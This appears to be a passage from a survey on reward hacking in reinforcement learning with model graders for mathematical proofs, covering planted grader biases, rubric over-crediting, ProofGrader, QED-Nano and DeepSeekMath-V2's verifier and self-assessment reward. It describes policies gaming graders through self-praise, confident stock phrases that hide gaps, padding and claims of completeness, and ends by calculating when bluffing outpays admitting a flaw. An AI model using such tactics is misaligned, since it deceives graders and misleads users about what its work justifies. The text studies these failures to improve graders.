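A proof can contain many sentences that pass a grader's checks without justifying a step. Suppose a criterion requires the proof to show that $n^3-n$ is divisible by 3, and the grader quotes "It is clearly divisible by 3." The quotation passes every check because it appears in the proof, isn't a heading or a request, and makes a true statement about $n$ rather than a claim about the proof's quality. But it gives no reason why $n^3-n$ is divisible by 3.

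Having the grader quote the proof works better when the proof omits the required content. In the graph theory problem where every model left out the assumption that the graph is connected, a grader with a criterion for that assumption would have had no passage to quote.

A developer could require the grader to quote two passages per criterion, one for the claim and one for its reason, and reject any pair that uses the same words for both. The policy could respond by writing "divisible by 3 by a standard property of consecutive integers", which gives the grader a second passage to quote but is hardly a reason. A program can confirm that the passage exists, but the grader still has to decide whether it is sufficient, which is at least a narrower question than whether the whole proof is complete. The rule would also wrongly flag permissible omissions unless the marking scheme listed them.

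### A planted preference for self-praise

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to tell which of a grader's many biases the policy is using. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time. In their set-up, called CHERRL, one model grader scores the answer against a rubric and another checks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The reward is

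$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the bonus had visibly pulled the reward away from the rubric score and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained on either health questions or instruction-following tasks. Without a planted bias, training raised its score on a related benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4 for health and from 31.7 to 33.3 for instruction following.

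| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Exploitation began | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Polite closings | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Stock words ("feel free") | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Instructions | Stock words ("empower") | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |
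| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |

Self-praise was slow to emerge, but it did the most damage, leaving the policy's performance on both tasks well below its starting level.

The odds ratio measures whether the feature tended to accompany good work in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio of 0.53 means that if 10 per cent of unsuccessful answers praised themselves, only about 5.6 per cent of successful ones did. Wang, Hao and colleagues argue that rewarding good work also reinforces the features that accompany it, so they become common sooner than features that accompany bad work.

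Six runs are too few to establish this. The three-part format and "feel free" have similar odds ratios, yet exploitation began 210 steps apart. The format was also harder to produce. When asked for it directly, the policy produced it 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features. How often a feature appears at the start of training probably matters too, as Lyu and colleagues' calculation implies. In two further runs, with polite closings on instruction tasks and a fixed format on health questions, the policy never exploited the bias, perhaps because such answers were too rare.

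If the account is roughly right, it is a problem for proofs. Good mathematicians often write "a direct computation shows", and the claim is usually true. A policy should therefore find that phrase sooner than "this proof is complete and rigorous", which is rare in good proofs and looks suspicious to anyone reading the log.

### Criteria that ask only whether something is there

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's apparent progress came from the grader's mistakes. They trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that the grader had newly credited but a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

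| Grader | Medical: new credit rejected | Science: new credit rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A stronger grader helps, since the weak one failed about seven times as often, but both failed in much the same ways. A model sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 17.9 per cent, the grader had inferred a claim that the answer never stated. In another 16.6 per cent, the answer made the main claim but left out the required rationale, contrast or qualifier. These omissions are roughly the closest medical equivalent to an unjustified step in a proof.

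Better grading didn't solve the problem with the rubrics. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 per cent went to checks for errors or unwanted content. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. The trained policy's answers covered more, but they were padded and contained more factual errors.

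Someone writing a marking scheme for proofs can make the same mistake with an item like "states that the product is divisible by 3". "Gives a reason why the product is divisible by 3" is a better item, although the grader may still infer a reason that the proof doesn't give.

### Tone, self-assessment and stock phrases

A proof can influence a grader through a confident tone ("it is beyond question that"), statements about its own correctness ("this proof is complete"), or phrases used in place of an argument ("a direct computation shows"). The evidence for these effects is uneven, and none of it comes from a controlled test on proofs.

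Researchers have tested tone mainly outside mathematics. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that model reviewers prefer research papers rewritten in more confident language with the same content, often enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance. The size of the effect depends on the judging prompt. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two candidate answers more assertive shifted the verdict towards it by 0 to 2 percentage points with one prompt and by 8 to 14 with another. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) comes near to testing confident tone in mathematics, but it rewrote only factual answers to sound certain and gave the mathematical solutions just a more polished layout. CHERRL doesn't address the question because the "tone" it tested was politeness.

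The evidence that claims sway model graders is strongest for statements about an answer's own correctness, because policies have learned to make them during training. That evidence covers science, health and instruction following. On mathematics, *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that remarks such as "Approximately 93% of people agree with this mathematical solution" raised the scores of wrong solutions. Such remarks are a more open appeal to the grader than "this proof is complete."

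A policy may not need to claim completeness to get wrong answers accepted. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics using graders that had no reference answer. With one grader, the share of a policy's answers that were accepted rose from 57 to 91 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 per cent. The accepted wrong answers were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions with a mistake, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 and getting 31.

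There are rules but no measurements for phrases that stand in for an argument, like the "straightforward simplification" that one IMO proof skipped. The marking instructions in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) call for a very poor grade if a proof calls a step trivial when it isn't immediately obvious. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) put similar rules in the prompt for a grader that they used to train a policy on textbook proofs. The prompt tells the grader to ignore any text in the proof meant to influence the marking, such as "assume missing details are standard", to credit only claims that the proof justifies, and to reject "well-known" as a reason on its own. The grader read each proof eight times and accepted it only if it found no error in any reading.

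These are sensible precautions, and the policy's accuracy rose from 51.5 to 79.5 per cent. But the same grader measured that accuracy, and Kong and colleagues didn't compare the grader with one that lacked the rules. The eight readings also help much less if they share a weakness. If each reading independently has a 50 per cent chance of missing a gap, all eight will miss it about once in 250 proofs. Extra readings don't help against a phrase that fools the model every time.

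The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could take a few hundred proofs, delete the argument for one lemma in each, and write four versions of the gap: a plain assertion, a confident assertion, an assertion followed by "this completes a fully rigorous proof", and one that begins "a direct computation shows". The grader's detection rate on each version would show which wording a policy is likely to learn. The same four wordings should also be tested in proofs where the step really is routine, because a grader that rejects every use of "a direct computation shows" will reject many good proofs.

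## Partial credit from a marking scheme: ProofGrader and QED-Nano

Some policies trained on rubrics for science and health questions learned to satisfy the rubric without giving better answers, and the same could happen with a marking scheme for proofs. Developers still want marking schemes because a pass-or-fail score often gives a policy nothing to learn from on hard problems.

### Learning from failed attempts

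Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes $G$ attempts. The chance that they all get the same pass-or-fail score, which leaves GRPO with nothing to reinforce, is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G,$$

as Agrawal, Liu and Huang note in *VeriGate* (2026). If the policy solves the problem 1 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of groups of 16 contain no success. On DAPO-MATH, a set of hard problems with checkable answers, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got no reward at all on 82.9 per cent of the problems. After one pass through the training data, it still got none on 78.2 per cent.

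Partial credit gives failed attempts different scores. If one attempt proves a useful lemma and gets 3 marks while the others get stuck and score 0, training reinforces the attempt with the lemma.

But training then depends on how well the grader ranks failures, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If 15 attempts score 0 and a sixteenth gets 1 mark for something trivial, its advantage is 3.87, the same as if it had scored 7.

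### ProofBench and ProofGrader

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately model graders give partial credit. Its collection, ProofBench, draws on 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, and is separate from Google DeepMind's IMO-ProofBench. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote a proof for every problem, and experts marked the resulting 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Two or more experts marked 41 per cent of the proofs, and they came within one mark of each other 87.5 per cent of the time.

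Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from reference solutions, using instructions based on Chen's guidance for problem captains. While testing earlier versions, the experts complained that many schemes gave marks for merely stating a lemma, definition or formula, and called this the most important problem to fix. Ma and colleagues revised the instructions in response. The experts judged about 85 per cent of the final schemes to be reasonable and of high quality.

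They then gave six models the same proofs to mark with different amounts of help. The table shows how far, on average, each model's marks were above or below the experts'.

| Grader | Problem only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
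| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

When graders had only the problem for reference, they all marked too high, by 0.9 to 2.6 points out of 7. Providing the marking scheme reduced this bias the most. Adding the reference solution to the scheme raised every grader's marks again. The scheme alone had made o3 slightly too strict, so this increase brought its bias close to zero.

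Marks can be inaccurate even when their average error is zero, because errors in opposite directions cancel. With both documents, o3's mark for a proof was still off by 0.96 on average. Its ranking of the three proofs for each problem, which matters more in GRPO, improved only a little, from 0.44 with no help to 0.50 with both documents. On this scale, 1 means perfect agreement with the experts' order and 0 means chance.

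The experts also worked from the same schemes as the graders, though they didn't treat them as strict checklists. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its marks agreed less with the experts', so some of the original agreement came from sharing a scheme. If a scheme gives a mark for something worthless, the expert and the grader may both award it, and comparing their marks won't reveal the error.

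The finished system, ProofGrader, gives o3 the scheme and the reference solution, allows it to credit other valid methods, and takes the median of five runs. Its marks are off by 0.93 on average. When Ma and colleagues examined its worst disagreements with the experts, they found that it sometimes gave too many marks to proofs that mirrored the scheme's structure or used sophisticated methods, even when central claims were false. It also mistook some fatal errors for minor gaps in justification. In other cases it gave too few marks, for example by demanding too much detail or deducting twice for one flaw.

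### Choosing the best of 16 proofs

To test whether graders can identify the better attempts at a problem, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. They then used each grader to pick the best proof for each problem. ProofGrader's picks had an average expert mark of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for a grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect. Always picking the proof with the highest expert mark would have given an average of 4.62.

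A pass-or-fail grader can't distinguish a proof worth 5 from one worth 7 if it passes both, or a 1 from a 4 if it fails both. In a conference poster on the same work, Ma and colleagues give the example of a proof for Problem 4 of the 2025 IMO that experts thought was worth 6. The proof established most of what it needed to, but a pass-or-fail grader rejected it because it contained an incorrect inequality and a false side claim.

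However, the difference between 2.48 and 4.14 overstates the benefit of graded marks, because ProofGrader also had a marking scheme and five runs, whereas none of the pass-or-fail graders had a scheme. Proofs chosen using o3's graded marks were significantly worse when o3 had no scheme, so the scheme accounts for part of the difference.

The proofs in this experiment were also fixed in advance. Ma and colleagues did not train a policy, which can change how it writes during training to suit the grader.

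### How QED-Nano's grader gives marks

Qu and colleagues did train a policy, QED-Nano, on marks of this kind. It has 4 billion parameters, which is small for a model that writes olympiad proofs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each of about 5,000 training problems, and a cheaper model, GPT-OSS-20B, used the schemes to mark the policy's attempts.

One of the problems concerns a sequence that starts at 1. Each new term is the number of divisors of the previous term plus a fixed number $c$, and the policy has to prove that the sequence eventually repeats. The scheme awards its seven marks as follows:

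- 1 mark for stating or proving that a number $m$ has at most $m/2 + 1$ divisors
- 4 marks for proving that the terms stay bounded
- 2 marks for deducing that the sequence eventually repeats

An attempt gets nothing for saying that the sequence repeats because it is bounded, unless the attempt proves the sequence is bounded. It can get the first mark by stating the fact about divisors without proof, which is acceptable because every divisor of $m$ except $m$ itself is at most $m/2$. However, an attempt can get this mark without making any progress on the hard part of the problem, and when every attempt in a group fails, that mark may determine what training reinforces.

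Some of the other schemes are more generous to unjustified steps. A geometry problem depends on a particular relation between two points, and an attempt that assumes the relation without proof can still get 3 marks for correctly deriving the rest. Another problem asks for the number of ways to draw two staircase paths across a grid without letting them touch. The answer is

$$\binom{8}{4}^2 - \binom{10}{4}\binom{6}{2} = 4900 - 3150 = 1750.$$

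Four of the seven marks are for things already in this line: the total number of pairs, the right expression to subtract, its value and the final answer. The scheme deducts only one mark for giving the formula without any justification.

GPT-OSS-20B is instructed to give no credit for merely asserted claims, which partly compensates for this. But the next instruction allows "conservative partial credit" for a plausible step with too little justification. A grader that finds an asserted lemma plausible could apply either instruction, and the marking scheme may award a mark for stating the lemma anyway.

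Qu and colleagues compared five sets of instructions before choosing these. They tested GPT-OSS-20B on 438 solutions to 22 problems from MathArena, where people mark models' solutions to recent contest problems. They subtracted each problem's average mark from the individual marks, then measured how far the model's adjusted marks were from the human ones. This ignores any leniency that applies equally to all solutions to a problem, which makes no difference in GRPO.

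| Instructions | What they emphasise | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| ProofBench, strict | Keep to the scheme and penalise missing steps | 1.21 |
| GIMO | Separate critical errors from gaps, and check the rest as if the gap were filled | 1.36 |
| ProofBench | Use the scheme as guidance and accept other methods | 1.43 |
| Simple | Match the proof to the checkpoints | 1.56 |
| OPC | Keep to the scheme and watch for bluffing | 1.57 |

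The OPC instructions, from *The Open Proof Corpus*, warn that language models often bluff. GPT-OSS-20B still had its largest error with these instructions, though by a small margin. The five versions differ in too many ways to show whether the warning helped, but it evidently wasn't enough to make the model a good marker.

Even the best error, 1.21 marks, is large for a problem on which the failed attempts differ by only one or two.

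### Scores before and after reinforcement learning

QED-Nano began as Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a general reasoning model. Qu and colleagues trained it to imitate proofs by the much larger DeepSeekMath-V2, then used reinforcement learning with the marking schemes. Gemini 3 Pro marked the proofs in the final tests. The scores below are the percentage of available marks earned on the two proof benchmarks and the percentage of correct answers on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems with final answers.

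| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Reinforcement learning raised the ProofBench score by 11.6 points but hardly changed the score on IMO-ProofBench, where nearly all the improvement came from imitation. It also raised accuracy by 10 points on IMO-AnswerBench, which checks only final answers, although the training problems required proofs. The policy is therefore unlikely to have learned only how to get high scores from a grader.

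The results don't show how much partial credit contributed, because Qu and colleagues report no comparison with a policy trained on pass-or-fail scores from the same grader. They had also removed problems on which the original model never succeeded, where the case for partial credit is strongest. As a result, only 2 or 3 per cent of the groups of 16 attempts at a problem contained no success, so pass-or-fail scores might have worked reasonably well on the remaining problems.

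### The proof of IMO 2025 Problem 2

An experienced marker on the team checked a sample of the final proofs for signs of reward hacking. The marker's most serious disagreement with Gemini 3 Pro was over Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, a geometry problem about two circles that meet at points $A$ and $B$. The problem defines several more points, and the solver must prove that a certain line is tangent to a circle through $B$.

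QED-Nano's ordinary attempt contained several small, easily fixed algebraic slips, and the reviewer gave it 6. Qu and colleagues also ran the model inside a refinement procedure from DeepSeekMath-V2, in which the model writes many proofs, marks them itself, revises the best ones and repeats these steps before submitting the proof with the highest mark.

The refined proof translated the whole problem into coordinates and skipped several major calculations. It introduced one result with the words "A straightforward (though lengthy) algebraic simplification shows that" but omitted the simplification, so a reader would have to do it to check the result.

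The reviewer found two errors in the algebra. The proof used $D$ first for a point and then for the constant $\gamma^2 + \Delta^2$, and later treated $D^2$, rather than $D$, as equal to that constant. One of the long expressions was also wrong.

Gemini 3 Pro gave the proof 7, but the reviewer gave it 0 because it contained algebraic errors, skipped calculations that were far from trivial, and lacked any interesting insight that might have earned partial credit.

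Qu and colleagues don't consider this deliberate reward hacking, because other models often tried similar approaches to the same problem. More generally, they found no clear evidence of reward hacking against Gemini 3 Pro. The reviewer agreed with Gemini's marks on most problems, though Gemini was sometimes a little generous. For example, it gave 6 to a proof about polynomials that missed some of the solutions, but the reviewer thought 4 was fair.

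Whether the model bluffed deliberately makes no difference to training, which would reinforce the proof either way if its grader made the same mistake.

The review also checked marks from Gemini 3 Pro rather than from GPT-OSS-20B, which gave the rewards during training. QED-Nano could have learned habits that exploit GPT-OSS-20B but that Gemini penalises. The rise in Gemini's marks on ProofBench suggests that such habits didn't dominate, but the published notes cover only 14 problems, too few to rule them out.

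### Marks for weak outlines

The reviewer also objected that the ProofBench marking scheme for Problem 6 of the same IMO gives one mark for a step far too trivial to deserve it. The problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. The uncovered squares form a permutation, and the mark is for restating the problem in terms of this permutation. That restatement was the only thing QED-Nano got right, with or without refinement.

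Until every attempt in a group earns this mark, an attempt that has barely started the problem can receive the advantage of 3.87 described earlier for earning it.

Without a scheme, the marks for weak attempts are much less reliable. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark olympiad proofs from 0 to 7 using only general descriptions such as "minor progress". It recognised complete proofs fairly well, but it marked those worth 0 to 4 too high and almost never gave less than 3. They describe this as a tendency to credit incomplete outlines. On proofs from MathArena, its marks were off by 2.32 on average, compared with 1.87 if every proof had been given the average mark.

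Adding a similar reference solution reduced the error only to 2.27. When the model also broke the reference solution into steps and wrote a marking scheme from them, the error fell to 1.49. A version that awarded marks for intermediate results reduced it to 1.26. The pattern was similar on a second set of proofs, although the reference solution alone helped more there.

### Marks that depend on a missing lemma

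A grader can mark each checkpoint accurately and still give a proof too high a total. Suppose a scheme gives 3 marks for proving a lemma and 4 for deducing the theorem from it. An attempt that asserts the lemma without proof and deduces the theorem correctly gets 4 out of 7 if the grader adds the marks, although it may have skipped everything difficult.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, study this fault in rubrics for other kinds of writing. Their method, GEAR, records which items depend on which others and reduces the credit for an item if a prerequisite is missing. The adjusted score for item $i$ is

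$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_j \bigl(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\bigr).$$

Here $p_i$ is the grader's score for the item, between 0 and 1, and the product runs over its prerequisites $j$. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains when prerequisite $j$ is missing, and they set it to 0.2 for a strong prerequisite. Suppose the grader gives 0.1 for the proof of the lemma and 0.9 for the deduction. The deduction's adjusted score is $0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2)$, or about 0.25, so it earns 1 mark instead of 3.6.

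Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with a simple sum and with a hard rule that gives no credit for an item whose prerequisite is missing. The table shows the results for a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B. The middle column measures credit given despite a missing prerequisite.

| Rule | Average benchmark score | Unsupported credit | Legitimate credit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 66.4 | 0.0922 | 100% |
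| Hard rule | 64.0 | 0 | 19% |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 0.0032 | 27% |

The hard rule removed all the unsupported credit but produced a worse policy than the simple sum. Lv and colleagues suggest that it discarded valid partial credit whenever the grader misjudged a prerequisite. GEAR also withheld most of the legitimate credit by this measure, but it kept 65 per cent on 300 human-labelled cases, compared with 23 per cent for the hard rule.

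The benchmarks covered medical advice, writing and legal reasoning, where one part of an answer can be useful even if another part is missing. A deduction from an unproved lemma doesn't prove the theorem, so the case for a hard rule is stronger in mathematics. But the rule would make false alarms more damaging. If the grader wrongly rejected the proof of the lemma in the seven-mark example, a complete proof would drop to 0 under the hard rule and to 4 under a simple sum.

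*PACE* (2026) keeps two separate totals when evaluating research proofs, so it doesn't have to choose between the two approaches. One total counts a checkpoint only if the argument establishes it completely, with no prerequisite missing. The other includes partial credit. But a GRPO reward must be a single number, so anyone training a policy would still have to decide how much partial credit should count.

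### Step scores that rise without better answers

Developers can divide the marks more finely by having a model score every step of a solution. Agrawal and colleagues trained a policy on the product of these step scores, using problems too hard for ordinary GRPO. The product rose quickly, but the share of correct answers stayed almost flat.

The flat line is weak evidence by itself, because every method tested solved almost none of these problems. Scores from two step-scoring models are more informative. The model that supplied the rewards gave the policy's solutions an average of 0.51, while a model not used in training gave them 0.03. The policy had apparently learned to write solutions that one particular model would score highly. One example that Agrawal and colleagues print is neatly divided into numbered steps and scores highly, but it contains a basic reasoning error.

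Their remedy, VeriGate, uses step scores only when every attempt in a group has failed the answer check. It also compares each step's score with the group average instead of rewarding a high total. On the same hard problems, VeriGate's solutions scored 0.20 with the scorer used in training and 0.14 with the outside scorer, which is much closer agreement.

Restricting step scores to failed groups made a large difference even without the other changes. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got 14.2 per cent of MATH-500 questions right when it trained on the product of step scores for every problem, and 39.6 per cent when the product applied only to failed groups. The higher score is about the same as with ordinary GRPO. Proof problems usually have no answer check, but a developer could use a strict pass-or-fail verdict instead and give partial credit only when no attempt passes.

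Marks can also reward visible effort. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained on ordinary rubric scores got stuck in loops of rewriting and rechecking its work in 48.1 per cent of its attempts at the 2025 AIME. They attribute this to scores rising when a solution corrects itself, even if the answer doesn't improve.

They reduced the looping to 26.5 per cent with a method that links each rubric item to the step it judges and reinforces or discourages only that step. The method also keeps the rubric score separate from the reward for a correct answer. If it worked for proofs, training could reinforce a sound derivation without reinforcing an unproved lemma in the next line. A deduction for a missing step would be harder to link, since there may be no text that corresponds to it.

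### What strictness can cost

Stricter grading would prevent many of these undeserved marks, but it can also make a model's answers worse. The refinement procedure that produced the bad proof of Problem 2 includes instructions to write rigorous proofs and reject attempts that fall short. Using 17 times as many tokens, it raised QED-Nano's overall score on IMO-ProofBench from 40 to 54 per cent, but it lowered the model's accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench from 66.3 to 58.3 per cent.

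Qu and colleagues explain that a model often reaches the right final answer by skipping details or making a reasonable simplifying assumption. The procedure rejects such solutions and replaces them with ones that look more rigorous but may be less accurate. However, it raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 61.5 to 69.8 per cent, so whether accuracy falls depends on the model. Perhaps GPT-OSS-20B was better at supplying the missing details.

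Both models had finished training by then, so the results don't show how training with a strict reward would have changed them. They do suggest that a model that can't justify a step may, when asked for rigour, write something that only looks like a justification. Qu and colleagues propose deducting more marks as training goes on, so that the policy can still learn from partial credit while it is weak and loses marks for gaps once it is stronger.

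## Marking down gaps and crediting admitted flaws: DeepSeekMath-V2

A policy trained like QED-Nano gains nothing by admitting that it couldn't prove a lemma, but DeepSeekMath-V2 can earn some reward by reporting the flaws in its own work. Shao and colleagues trained it with a verifier that reads each proof without a reference solution or a marking scheme for the problem and takes marks off for omissions.

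### Three scores for a proof

The verifier gives one of three scores:

- 1 if the proof is completely correct and demonstrates every step clearly
- 0.5 if it is generally correct but omits some details or contains minor errors
- 0 if it doesn't address the problem, contains a fatal error or has a severe omission

A proof that relies on a result from a paper must also prove that result to score 1. Read literally, this rule is stricter than the USEMO scheme that accepts a citation of Mihăilescu's theorem.

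The proof that calls $n^3-n$ "clearly divisible by 3" would presumably score 0.5, and the claim that it is "clearly divisible by 6" would score 0. An olympiad proof that asserts its key lemma without proving it could get either score, because the rules don't define a severe omission and the verifier has to learn from expert marks which omissions are severe.

Other systems treat flaws differently. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model write a proof, then repeatedly check and revise it. Their verifier separates critical errors, which are false statements or faulty logic, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. It skips steps that depend on a critical error, but after a justification gap it assumes the step's conclusion is true and checks the rest. *AdvancedMathBench*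 (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test on university and doctoral-exam proofs, sorts flaws by their consequences. *Proof-RM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier that only accepts or rejects a proof.

| System | Treatment of a lemma stated without proof |
|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 0.5 if the missing proof is a detail, 0 if the omission is severe |
| Huang and Yang | A justification gap, after which the verifier assumes the lemma and continues |
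| AdvancedMathBench | Fatal if it invalidates the whole argument, recoverable if a small addition repairs it |
| Proof-RM | Reject if the gap is critical, accept if the omission is minor |

Huang and Yang's approach is the most useful for revising a proof, since it shows whether everything after the gap works. But it doesn't determine the proof's score. They say that a proof fails if it has a major gap nobody can repair, while a minor gap may just be concise writing. In their experience, the verifier seldom missed critical errors but sometimes objected to nearly trivial steps, though they didn't measure how often either happened.

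### Correct scores with invented objections

To train their verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write and refine proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. The verifier had to write down its objections and then give a score. If it followed the required format, its reward was

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

where $s'$ is its own score and $s$ is the expert's.

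This reward doesn't depend on the verifier's objections. Suppose an expert gives the proof about $n^3-n$ a score of 0.5 because it doesn't justify divisibility by 3. The verifier could falsely claim that the factoring is wrong, also give the proof 0.5, and get the full reward. A policy that revised its proof in response would rewrite the correct factoring and leave the gap.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check the objections. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those ratings. It gives 0 if every objection is unfounded, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all are valid. An analysis whose objections are all valid still gets only 0.5 if it is badly worded or its score doesn't fit its objections. Multiplying the verifier's reward by this rating reduces the reward for the invented complaint about factoring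 from 1 to 0.

The second grader's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. Since the verifier had trained on that grader's ratings, part of the rise may reflect learning what the grader accepts.

The second grader also doesn't penalise missed gaps. Under its instructions, an analysis that reports no defects counts as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the score reward penalises them.

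The second grader should make the verifier less likely to mention small gaps, according to a calculation that Shao and colleagues don't make. Suppose the verifier assigns probability $p$ to a minor gap being real. If the gap is real, the expert gave the proof 0.5, and otherwise the expert gave it 1. Passing the proof earns a reward of 0.5 if the gap is real and 1 if it isn't. Objecting earns 1 if the gap is real. If it isn't, objecting earns 0.5 without the second grader and 0 with it. Objecting therefore has the higher expected reward when $p$ is above one half without the second grader, but only when $p$ is above two thirds with it. For a suspected fatal gap, the threshold is one half either way.

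*AdvancedMathBench* avoids this bias because its experts recorded errors throughout each proof, not just the first. Its second grader compares the verifier's analysis with the expert's, so the verifier also loses marks for errors it misses. Kong and colleagues found that this grader agreed with human assessments 96.7 per cent of the time. They used it to train a verifier and to test whether general models rejected invalid proofs for the right reasons.

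| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with sound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections failed the stricter test, which also checked the reasons for rejecting. Across all 11 models and settings, this check lowered the rejection rate by 12.3 points on average. Without such a check, a verifier in training would therefore often get full reward for a faulty objection.

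Yang and colleagues had a cruder version of the problem. They rewarded their verifier only for a correct verdict, and some of its reasoning degenerated into repetition. One output repeated a plan to look for errors several times, listed only vague faults such as "invalid assumptions", and correctly rejected the proof. They added another model to flag incoherent reasoning, and it flagged 0.6 to 2 per cent of outputs in one stretch of training. But this model doesn't check the mathematics, so it would pass a made-up objection that was fluently written.

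One of the bad proofs that their data-generation method produced relies on "a known inequality" for positive numbers:

$$\frac{w}{x}+\frac{x}{y}+\frac{y}{z}+\frac{z}{w} \geq \frac{w+x+y+z}{(wxyz)^{1/4}}$$

The inequality is false for 27, 1/9, 1/2187 and 729, whose product is 1, because the left side is about 513 and the right side about 756. After training, the smallest verifier correctly rejected 55.6 per cent of proofs with made-up results like this one, up from 41.3 per cent, and 56.8 per cent of proofs with incomplete logic, up from 42.7 per cent.

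Another way to make the reward depend on the verifier's reasons is to score its verdict on each step. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give the verifier a reward of 0.65 if steps 5 and 6 of a proof are wrong and it flags only step 6, even though its overall verdict is right. Flagging a sound step also lowers the reward. This method needs reliable labels for every step, which they get from Lean.

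### When admitting a flaw pays

When Shao and colleagues first asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the policy follow every proof with a self-assessment in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z, \qquad R_Z = \bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,m.$$

Here $R_Y$ and $s$ both denote the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the policy's score for its own proof, and $m$ is the rating given to the objections in the self-assessment. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of 0. The prompt includes a warning that cheating will be penalised, but the reward never falls below 0.

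Shao and colleagues say that this design rewards honesty over false claims of correctness. A calculation that isn't in their paper shows that this depends on the verifier's detection rate. Suppose the policy has identified a fatal gap in its proof. The verifier catches the gap with probability $d$ and otherwise gives the proof a score of 1. Assume also that accurate self-assessments get full marks, so $m=1$.

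| What the policy does | Reward if caught | Reward if missed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the proof is complete | 0 | 1 | $1-d$ |
| Admits the gap only in the self-assessment | 0.24 | 0.76 | $0.24d+0.76(1-d)$ |
| Admits the gap in the proof itself | 0.24 | Not applicable | 0.24 |

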